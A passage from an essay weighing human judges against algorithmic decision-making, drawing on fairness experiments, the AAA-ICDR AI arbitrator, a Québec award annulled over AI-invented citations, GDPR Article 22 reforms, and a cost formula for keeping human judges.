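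| Change to the procedure | Effect on fairness rating, first experiment | Effect, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Reasoning that people can follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

The fairness gap between judge and algorithm in the second experiment is about a third of a standard deviation, close to the one Bigman and Gray found when they stated success rates. A hearing and a clear explanation together raised perceived fairness about as much as using an algorithm lowered it, so participants thought a machine that offered both was about as fair as a judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It could help a government whose judges now decide on paper without explaining themselves. But participants thought a judge who held a hearing and explained the decision was fairer than a machine that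 offered both.

The results for hearings bear on Lind and Tyler's explanation. In the larger experiment, a hearing raised the judge's rating by 0.36 and the machine's by 0.23, a difference that Chen and colleagues rightly say could be due to chance. But the increase was also larger for the judge in the smaller experiment, at 0.47 compared with 0.13 for the machine. People evidently value a hearing before a machine, but they may value it less than a hearing before a person.

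Participants did not fully accept what the text told them about accuracy. They thought the algorithm was right less often than the judge, and this belief accounted for an estimated 29% of the gap in fairness. The belief that the algorithm considered the facts less thoroughly accounted for another 27%. Doubts about whether it understood John's perspective explained 12%, and doubts about whether he had a chance to speak explained 2%.

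That leaves about 30% of the gap, or less than a fifth of a point on the seven-point scale. This remainder might reflect a preference for human judges as such, or a worry that nobody asked about, such as software faults. Someone who thinks people want to be understood for its own sake could add the 12% to it. All these shares depend on the assumption that nothing unmeasured influenced both what participants believed about the decision-maker and how fair they thought it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify this. But if the estimates are roughly right, more than half of the preference came from expectations about the quality of the decision.

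The gap was 0.35 points for the camera, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the prison sentence. The differences between these gaps are small enough to be due to chance, though their order fits the view that human judgment matters most when the state punishes people.

### A judge who barely looks

A follow-up with 7,651 participants tested a compromise in which a human consults an algorithm's recommendation and has the final say. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this eliminated the gap even when the human scarcely reviewed the recommendation. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. This fits an earlier result from Bigman and Gray. When 100 people could choose who should decide about Jason, 64 wanted the doctor with advice from the computer, 32 wanted the doctor alone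 and 4 wanted the computer.

The finding fits poorly with the views of Tasioulas and Susienka, who value a judge because she commits herself to a decision or bears its moral weight. A judge who glances at a recommendation and signs it does little of either, yet participants thought her procedure as fair as an ordinary judge's. They may mainly want someone who could step in if the program went badly wrong, or they may assume that a judge who signs an order must have thought about it, despite the description they read. Either way, the result supports Green's fear that nominal oversight falsely reassures the public, a danger the study calls "human-washing".

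### When people choose the machine

The preference for people extends beyond judges. In *What do the public expect from online crime reporting?*, Bradford, Kyprianides and colleagues (2024) found that people in Britain would rather report a crime to a human operator than to a chatbot, apparently because they saw humans as more trustworthy and sensitive. But in studies of traffic enforcement and university admissions, people have sometimes preferred automated decisions.

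People may also prefer algorithms when their own money is involved. In the experiment in *Ruled by robots* (2024), over 60% of participants wanted an algorithm rather than a person to decide how to redistribute earnings. Their reason was not that they expected a human to be biased. Yet they rated decisions more highly when humans made them, so what people choose beforehand can differ from what they approve of afterwards. Their ratings depended mainly on their own material interests and ideas of fairness, so any survey of people who have just won or lost a case needs to be interpreted with caution.

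Expecting bias does seem to matter in other settings. D'Amato suggested in 1977 that law might seem more impartial to ordinary people if computers took over some of the work of judges, whom many suspected of class prejudice. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Bigman, Yam and colleagues (2021) found that people became more willing to let an algorithm decide who should receive scarce treatment after reading about racial and economic inequality in medicine. In the robot-court follow-up, however, Black liberals still saw the combination of human and machine as less fair than a human alone.

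People who switch to a machine to avoid a prejudiced official may still value human judgment for its own sake but care more about avoiding prejudice.

### The human touch

Hardly anyone in these experiments had a real case at stake. Mandeep Dhami, a psychologist who has worked with criminal offenders, reports that they prefer a human judge to an algorithm even when they know the human might make more errors. "They want that human touch," she told the mathematician Hannah Fry, whose book *Hello World* (2018) Tasioulas quotes.

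Tasioulas finds "more than a grain of wisdom" in what the offenders want. In his view, they sense the value of answerability. He compares their preference to people's wish to choose their own husband or wife, even if a benevolent parent or a government data analyst would choose better. Few would dismiss that wish as habit.

Dhami disagrees with the offenders and would choose the algorithm. Habit could explain their preference, since every judge they have met was human. They may also doubt that the machine would make fewer errors in their own cases, even when told that it makes fewer overall, much as participants doubted the algorithm that judged John Smith. And a guilty defendant can benefit from errors. A burglar who thinks he can convince a judge of a false story has reason to prefer a less accurate judge, and that preference is entirely about results.

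Dhami's remark is also one researcher's impression, without a count of how many offenders felt this way or how strongly. The preference would support Tasioulas better if it came from people who expected the same sentence from a human or a machine, such as those who have pleaded guilty to an offence with a fixed penalty and so have nothing to gain from a gullible judge. If they still wanted a human to pass sentence, and said this was because they wanted to hear it from someone who would take responsibility, disbelief and self-interest would not explain their preference very well.

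### From a preference to a reason

Many people can sincerely prefer something that has no intrinsic value. In the 1950s, many white Americans would have chosen a white doctor over a better Black one, but that does not show that being treated by a white doctor had intrinsic value. A government may still respect people's preferences to maintain public trust, but that is an instrumental reason.

The preference supports the claim of intrinsic value only if it is evidence of something besides itself. Philosophers often use judgments about cases as such evidence, as when they appeal to the common belief that breaking a promise is wrong even if no harm follows. Such a judgment is stronger evidence when people keep it after learning the facts, and when it responds to the features that are supposed to explain it. The white patients' preference fails as evidence because it responded to skin colour,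 which has no bearing on what a doctor owes a patient.

John Stuart Mill proposed that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who have experienced both. Very few people have had both a human and a machine decide serious cases of theirs. A small-claims court could come closer to Mill's test by assigning volunteers to a judge for one claim and a program for another, then asking which they would choose next time. Researchers would need to show the volunteers both track records and check that they believed the figures. The researchers could then gradually raise the program's advantage in accuracy to learn how many extra errors each volunteer would accept to keep the judge.

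They should also vary the judge, letting people choose between one who had studied the file and would defend the decision and one who merely signed the program's draft. If people would accept more errors to have the first judge, their preference would match the reasons that Tasioulas gives. The robot-court follow-up suggests that it might not. But success rates mattered to Bigman and Gray's participants only when they could compare the rates directly, and people may likewise care whether a judge is careful or careless only when they can compare the two.

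Even an informed and discriminating preference for human decision-makers could be a product of upbringing, and people without that preference might still be missing something valuable. A slave with a kind master may be content, but that doesn't show that freedom is worthless. Experiments can help show whether people value human judgment for its own sake by ruling out some other explanations, particularly that they doubt what they are told about a machine's accuracy. But experiments can't settle how much we owe a defendant who doesn't care who judges him.

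### Woods on robophobia

The legal scholar Woods, in *Robophobia*, sees much of the preference for humans as a bias that causes deaths and wastes money. He cites studies in which patients would pay more for a human provider, or preferred one even after learning that the machine was more effective. The psychologist Paul Meehl campaigned in the 1950s for doctors to use statistical predictions, and later reviews of the evidence supported him, but Woods notes that doctors still trust their intuitions over these predictions.

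Woods's driving examples are less convincing. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the governor shut the programme down, whereas 1,010 deaths involving human drivers in the state that year brought no comparable response. But Uber's cars had driven only a few million miles, and American drivers kill roughly one person per 100 million miles. One death is weak evidence, but it gave the governor no reason to think the cars were safer. Woods also reports that Teslas using driver assistance had about one-seventh as many accidents per mile as the average American car. But drivers tend to use that system on motorways, where accidents are rarer anyway.

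Woods thinks the crucial question is whether an algorithm outperforms the present method. That is nearly right for cars, because a car does not pass judgment on the people around it. But to treat it as the crucial question in a courtroom is to assume that only results matter, which is the point in dispute. Lobel assumes the same when comparing people and machines. Woods accepts that patients might be better off with human doctors if they feel that these doctors treat them with dignity, but he adds that doctors' prejudices can lead them to miss diseases in underserved groups that an algorithm would catch.

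His charge of bias is strongest when someone else bears the risk of the preference. A patient who knowingly chooses a less accurate doctor takes the extra risk himself, and may have good reasons to. But the 28% of participants who kept the doctor when the computer was far more successful were deciding for Jason, a child who had no say.

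## Where the two kinds of reason call for different arrangements

Participants in the robot-court follow-up accepted a judge who barely looks at a program's recommendation before approving it, and governments could supply such judges very cheaply. Someone who wants a judge to take responsibility for the decision has reason to criticise this arrangement, as does someone who only wants fewer mistakes, but they would replace it with different arrangements.

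### A human face on a machine's decision

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues separate whether a person really influences a decision from whether a person appears to. By influence they mean some real discretion over the particular case, such as the power to override the machine, so the engineers who built the system don't count. This gives four possibilities:

| | A person influences the case | No person influences the case |
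|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to decide** | "Manifest humanity": an ordinary trial | "Skeuomorphic humanity": a clerk who cannot depart from the rules |
| **A machine appears to decide** | "Faux automation": moderators secretly doing what users think software does | "Full automation": a lottery draw |

A skeuomorph is a feature that designers keep from an older technology after it has lost its function, like the shutter click of a phone camera. In one example, a clerk at a motor vehicle office turns away a driver whose insurance card is on his phone instead of on paper. The driver pleads because a person seems able to make an exception, but the clerk has no authority to make one.

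The driver wastes his effort and may never find the official who could have helped. Citizens also can't debate whether to automate a task if they think people are still doing it. Apart from these bad results, the pretence may also wrong the driver, because it invites him to give reasons to someone who cannot act on them.

The English court clerk who used to apply the debt formula was in much the same position, since a debtor could easily have thought someone was weighing her circumstances. Even someone who values human judgment should prefer an openly automated system to an official with no power to use judgment, as long as the debtor knows how to reach the judge.

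A person can be useful without making the decision. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues mention the view that a person should tell a patient he is dying, even if a machine made the prognosis. A court could similarly give the losing party some human attention by having an officer explain a machine's ruling face to face, say openly that a machine made it, and help with an appeal.

### The AI arbitrator and the responsible author

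In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) announced an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. Developers trained it on the association's past construction awards. The parties check its summaries of their submissions. According to a one-page guide from AAA-ICDR (2025), it then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises if necessary and issues. Both sides have to agree to use it, and it is available only for low-value cases, according to *International Arbitration*, a briefing from the law firm Akin.

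In its announcement, the association put people "at the core of every decision". Whether they are depends on what the arbitrators do with the drafts. An arbitrator decides the case if she reads the documents and rejects any draft she disagrees with, but not if she only corrects the spelling and signs. The award looks the same either way. Counting revisions would not show which she did, since arbitrators might leave a draft unchanged either because it is good or because they have not read it properly. The association could learn more by mixing a few deliberately flawed drafts with the real ones and seeing how many the arbitrators caught.

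Meliniotis argues that the state should enforce a ruling only if courts can supervise the process and the ruling has a responsible human author, someone who can own the result as her judgment and answer for it. He does not require the author to be wise or compassionate. She need not even give reasons, since English courts generally enforce an award without reasons if the parties agreed to one. So on his view, a court would enforce a human arbitrator's unexplained award but not a machine's carefully explained one.

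He defends his view by distinguishing responsibility from liability. The law protects arbitrators from being sued over their decisions, but an arbitrator who signs an award still undertakes to answer for it professionally. That undertaking means little if she has given no reasons and nobody can sue her. Tasioulas wants the losing party to learn why she lost. His account better explains what a human arbitrator adds, though it would cover fewer of the awards that courts now enforce.

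Meliniotis is more worried about people deciding with a program's help than about machines deciding alone. An adjudicator with hundreds of pages to read and little time asks a program to pick out the issues and suggest a decision. The program's output determines which delays matter and how each side is paraphrased before he has formed any view. Over time he turns from an author into an editor, and then into a "mere publisher". Once judges accept that a program can do this work, they will struggle to explain why a person must still sign. Meliniotis would therefore allow programs to check arithmetic, and at most to help word conclusions the decision-maker has already reached independently. He would not let them summarise submissions, identify issues or weigh evidence.

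This line is stricter than the one courts draw for human assistants. American judges have long had law clerks who summarise the arguments and draft opinions, and lawyers still treat the judge as the author if she has tested the draft against the file and agrees with it. She could test a machine's draft the same way. But Meliniotis is right that a summary affects what a reader looks for. A judge could avoid much of this effect by reading the file and writing down a provisional view before opening the draft.

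A Canadian case shows why such a record may become necessary. A care provider and its association claimed about C$1.2 million from Québec's health authority, and an arbitrator rejected the claim because they had missed a 90-day deadline. None of the legal sources he relied on existed. The Québec Superior Court annulled his award in April 2026, in a judgment that the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2026) quotes at length in translation. The court inferred that the arbitrator had delegated his decision-making to an AI, although parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide. This was apparently the first time a court had set aside an AI-drafted award, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*.

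The court also gave a reason based on results, which was that a proper check of the authorities might have changed the arbitrator's mind. It added that awards in which AI played a smaller part might survive. It did not have to consider an arbitrator who signs an unread draft that cites real authorities and reaches the right answer. Someone who cares about answerability would annul that award, even though its result gives no reason to. But without false citations, which exposed the arbitrator in Québec, nobody might find out that the draft went unread. As drafts improve, courts that care who decided will need other evidence, such as a dated note of the arbitrator's own view.

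### What the law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, which contains the right against solely automated decisions that Huq examined, allows these decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. European regulators saw early on that companies might avoid the rule by having a person simply sign off on automated decisions. Their guidelines, which Brennan-Marquez and colleagues quote, require the involvement of someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, "rather than just a token gesture".

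The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023. A German lender had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even if the lender formally makes the final decision. In February 2025 the court added that a customer who had been refused a phone contract costing about €10 a month could demand an intelligible explanation of how a program had used her data.

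The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was abandoning a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that human intervention might become "a formal rather than meaningful safeguard". National governments resisted part of the change. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, kept a prohibition with limited exemptions. But the Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

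EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations with the European Parliament could begin only after Parliament had agreed its own position. The original Article 22 applies until the two sides pass an amendment.

Britain has already changed its version, in effect moving from human decisions by default towards machine decisions with human review on request. Under rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that took effect in early 2026, organisations may make most significant decisions by machine if they tell the people affected and let them put their side, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. A general prohibition remains only for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records, and it has exceptions.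 A decision counts as automated if no person was meaningfully involved.

Some countries have stricter rules for courts. Since 1978 French law has barred judges from basing a decision that assesses someone's behaviour on an automated profile of that person's personality. The EU's AI Act classes programs that help judges or arbitrators research or apply the law as high-risk, and so requires human oversight of them. Recital 61 adds that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity", but a recital only guides interpretation and creates no duty of its own. The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. In July 2026 the EU postponed them, until December 2027 for court systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Meliniotis objects that the Act relies on keeping a human in the loop and so does nothing about the slow loss of judgment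 he fears.

In 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, asked ChatGPT whether an autistic boy was exempt from paying fees for his therapy, and included its answers in a ruling for the boy. In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached his decision before consulting ChatGPT. But the court held that AI must not replace human reasoning in judging, and ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines, which the council did that December.

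These laws reflect a mixture of reasons. A lender cannot escape Article 22 by proving that its program is more accurate than its staff, so the article is not only about results. But its restriction is waived when automation is necessary for a contract, which would be odd if the article were only about dignity or answerability. Britain's safeguards serve both purposes, since a person who reviews a decision may both correct an error and answer for the outcome. The Colombian court worried about invented information and bias, which better machines might overcome, but its rule against replacing human reasoning would apply even to a perfect machine.

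### The price of a human decision

Suppose human judges get 8% of benefits appeals wrong and a program gets 3% wrong. In 10,000 appeals the judges make 800 mistakes and the program makes 300, so keeping the judges costs 500 extra wrong decisions. Let *v* be the value, apart from results, of having a person decide one case, and let *c* be the harm done by one wrong decision. The judges are then worth keeping only if

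10,000*v* > 500*c*, which means *v* > 0.05*c*

If a wrong decision does £6,000 of harm, a human decision must be worth more than £300 for its own sake. If the judges also cost more to run, that threshold rises by the extra cost per case.

Better machines raise the minimum *v* that justifies keeping human judges, but only to 0.08*c*, the level for a program that never erred, because human judges can't cause more avoidable errors than they make. Someone who thinks a human decision is worth a tenth of the harm of an error should therefore keep the judges however good the machines become, while someone who puts it at a fiftieth should already have replaced them. Better machines could change the conclusion only for people whose estimates lie between 0.05*c* and 0.08*c*. A government that wants to keep human judges can also lower this minimum by training them to make fewer mistakes.

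The formula shows that high stakes alone are not a reason to prefer a human judge. A wrongful murder conviction does far more harm than a wrongful parking fine, so using a less accurate human judge does more harm in a murder trial too. Someone who thinks only that the consequences are graver therefore has a reason to choose the more accurate judge. To want people for murder trials and machines for parking fines, one has to believe that *v* rises faster than *c*. One reason to believe this is that a murder verdict condemns someone in the name of the community, which a parking fine hardly does.

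### Whether the value can be weighed

Tasioulas, Susienka and Henderson all accept that other considerations can outweigh the value of human judgment, but none of them says how much it would take. Bigman and Gray's experiment implies a rough estimate. For the 28% of participants who kept the doctor despite 20 extra failures per 100, *v* was apparently above 0.2*c*, and for the rest it was lower. However, this estimate reflects what participants would give up for human judgment, which may differ from what it is worth.

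Meliniotis would reject the calculation, since he holds that a ruling may be enforced only if it has a human author. His view is easy to accept when the gap in accuracy is small. But if human tribunals erred in 30% of cases and a program in 1%, he would still have to send people to the tribunals. He could rightly say that the state should improve the tribunals instead. If the state had tried and failed, though, many of the people wrongly refused would struggle to see how his principle had benefited them.

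Adding up cases also assumes that each human decision is worth the same. If a judge's answerability is worth nothing when she gets the law wrong, only the 9,200 correct decisions count, and the break-even value per decision rises slightly to about 0.054*c*. Self-rule is a bigger problem for this method, because a community might govern itself just as fully if its members judged crimes and left benefits appeals to a program. Human judges in the appeals would then add little to self-rule. Answerability is different, because giving one claimant an answer does not compensate another who gets none.

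The formula also leaves out who is harmed. For every 20 claimants who have a human judge, one suffers a wrong decision that the program would have avoided. Scanlon imagines a man trapped under equipment in a television station, getting painful shocks. Engineers can free him only by interrupting a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks they should free him however many viewers there are, because no viewer has a complaint as serious as his. A claimant who loses her home through an avoidable mistake could similarly argue that none of the other 19 would have had as serious a complaint about missing a human hearing.

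One answer is that nobody knows in advance who will suffer the mistake, and each claimant might accept a 5% risk in return for a human judge. But some claimants, such as those with poor English or missing documents, may face a much higher risk than others. The answer is also weak if the judges are there for the community's benefit, such as letting citizens govern themselves, because a few of the poorest citizens should not have to suffer most of the harm from mistakes.

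### Letting the judge decide first

A court may be able to reduce errors without giving up human decisions. Suppose the judge decides each appeal alone, and the program gives its own answer only afterward. If their mistakes are unrelated and every appeal has two possible outcomes, the program will disagree with 776 of the judge's 800 errors. It will also wrongly disagree with 276 of her 9,200 correct decisions. A second judge would then settle these 1,052 disagreements, about a tenth of all the appeals.

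If the second judge decides 70% of the disputed cases correctly, she makes about 316 errors. Adding the 24 errors that the first judge and the program both made gives a total of about 340, compared with 300 for the program alone, so *v* now has to exceed only 0.004*c*. To make fewer errors than the program, the second judge would have to decide more than about 74% of the disputed cases correctly, which is the share she would get right by always siding with the program.

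Real errors are related, because some files confuse everyone, and people often override programs when they should not. A court would have to measure both effects on its own cases. The arrangement also saves no judges' time. Still, it suggests that much of the apparent conflict between accuracy and human judgment comes from the order in which people and machines do the work. A program used after a judge has decided can correct her without framing the case for her. Meliniotis allows programs to help only after the decision-maker has reached a conclusion, and the Colombian court excused the judge in Cartagena because he had reached his conclusion before using one.

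### Choosing the machine

If people disagree about the value of a human decision, perhaps each litigant should choose between a human judge and a program. In benefits appeals, someone who cares mainly about accuracy could choose the program, and someone who wants to be heard by a person could accept the greater risk of error. This would also partly answer the complaint about who bears that risk, because the people bearing it would be those who wanted a judge.

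Whether a litigant may give up a human judge depends on whom the judge is meant to serve. Susienka would allow it, and if recognition is owed to the defendant, he can presumably waive it. If the judge is there so that the community can judge its own members, the community has a stake too. Role-reversal explains the limits on waiving a jury in the same way. On the results-based view, litigants should have a choice only if it improves outcomes, and sometimes it will not. For example, a claimant who knows that her case is weak may choose whichever decision-maker is more likely to err in her favour, at taxpayers' expense.

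A choice can also be less free than it looks. If a program answers in a day and a judge takes two years, a claimant with no money for rent will choose the program whatever she thinks about answerability. Officials might then cite such choices as proof that nobody wants judges. To learn what claimants prefer, the state would have to offer similar waits, or pay them benefits while they wait.

In private disputes both sides have to agree, and it matters when they do. Meliniotis considers two companies that promise to obey whatever a program decides about a future dispute. He found no reported English case on such a promise, but argues that the courts should refuse to enforce it. Courts do enforce contracts that tie interest to the Bank of England's base rate, but the Bank announces a figure without weighing rival claims. He would allow the companies to see the program's answer first and then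 settle on those terms, because their own agreement would then bind them, rather than the program's decision.

But by then the losing company knows it has lost and has less reason to agree, so a rule against advance promises would remove most of the benefit of using a program. Two experienced companies also know what they are giving up, and it is hard to see how a machine's ruling on the price of concrete insults either of them. Meliniotis's best reply is that the state would be using its power to enforce a decision that nobody answers for, and that private parties cannot consent to this on the state's behalf. That reason seems stronger when bailiffs are about to evict a family than when one company owes another money. Advance consent also counts for much less from a tenant who signed a landlord's standard form.

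### Four arrangements compared

The table below is about a serious decision by the state, such as a prison sentence or an order that takes away someone's home. For the positions that hold that human judgment has intrinsic value, all four arrangements are assumed to be equally accurate.

None of the positions supports having a human sign a machine's draft without really reviewing it, although the public seems to find that arrangement fair.

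| Position | Machine alone | Machine, with appeal to a human | Human signs a machine's draft | Human decides with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-reversal | Unacceptable without strong countervailing reasons | Better, but the community judges only those who appeal | Little better than the machine alone | Acceptable |
| Answerability | Unacceptable without strong countervailing reasons | Acceptable if the human hears the case afresh and gives reasons | Unacceptable unless the signer makes the reasons her own | Acceptable if the stated reasons are the judge's |
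| Human author as a strict condition | Never acceptable | Doubtful, since a ruling that nobody appeals has no human author | Unacceptable | Acceptable if the judge reaches her own view first |
| Dignity | Unacceptable in the gravest cases, unless the person freely chooses it | Acceptable if people can really use the appeal | Unacceptable, since nobody bears the weight of the decision | Acceptable if the judge attends to the person |
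| Social equality | Acceptable if nobody can use the machine to rule over others | Acceptable, with safeguards against the appeal judge | No gain over the machine alone | Acceptable, with safeguards against the judge |
| Non-domination | Unacceptable unless citizens control the machine and can contest its rulings | Acceptable if citizens control the final appeal | No gain unless the signer can refuse | Acceptable if others can review the judge |
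| Results, favouring machines | Best where the machine makes fewer errors | Acceptable if appeals correct more errors than they introduce | Wasteful | Acceptable only if it beats the machine alone |
| Results, favouring oversight | Acceptable only with audits and a means of stopping the machine | Useful, but needs audits for errors that nobody appeals | Harmful if it gives false reassurance | Best where tests show that the judge improves decisions |
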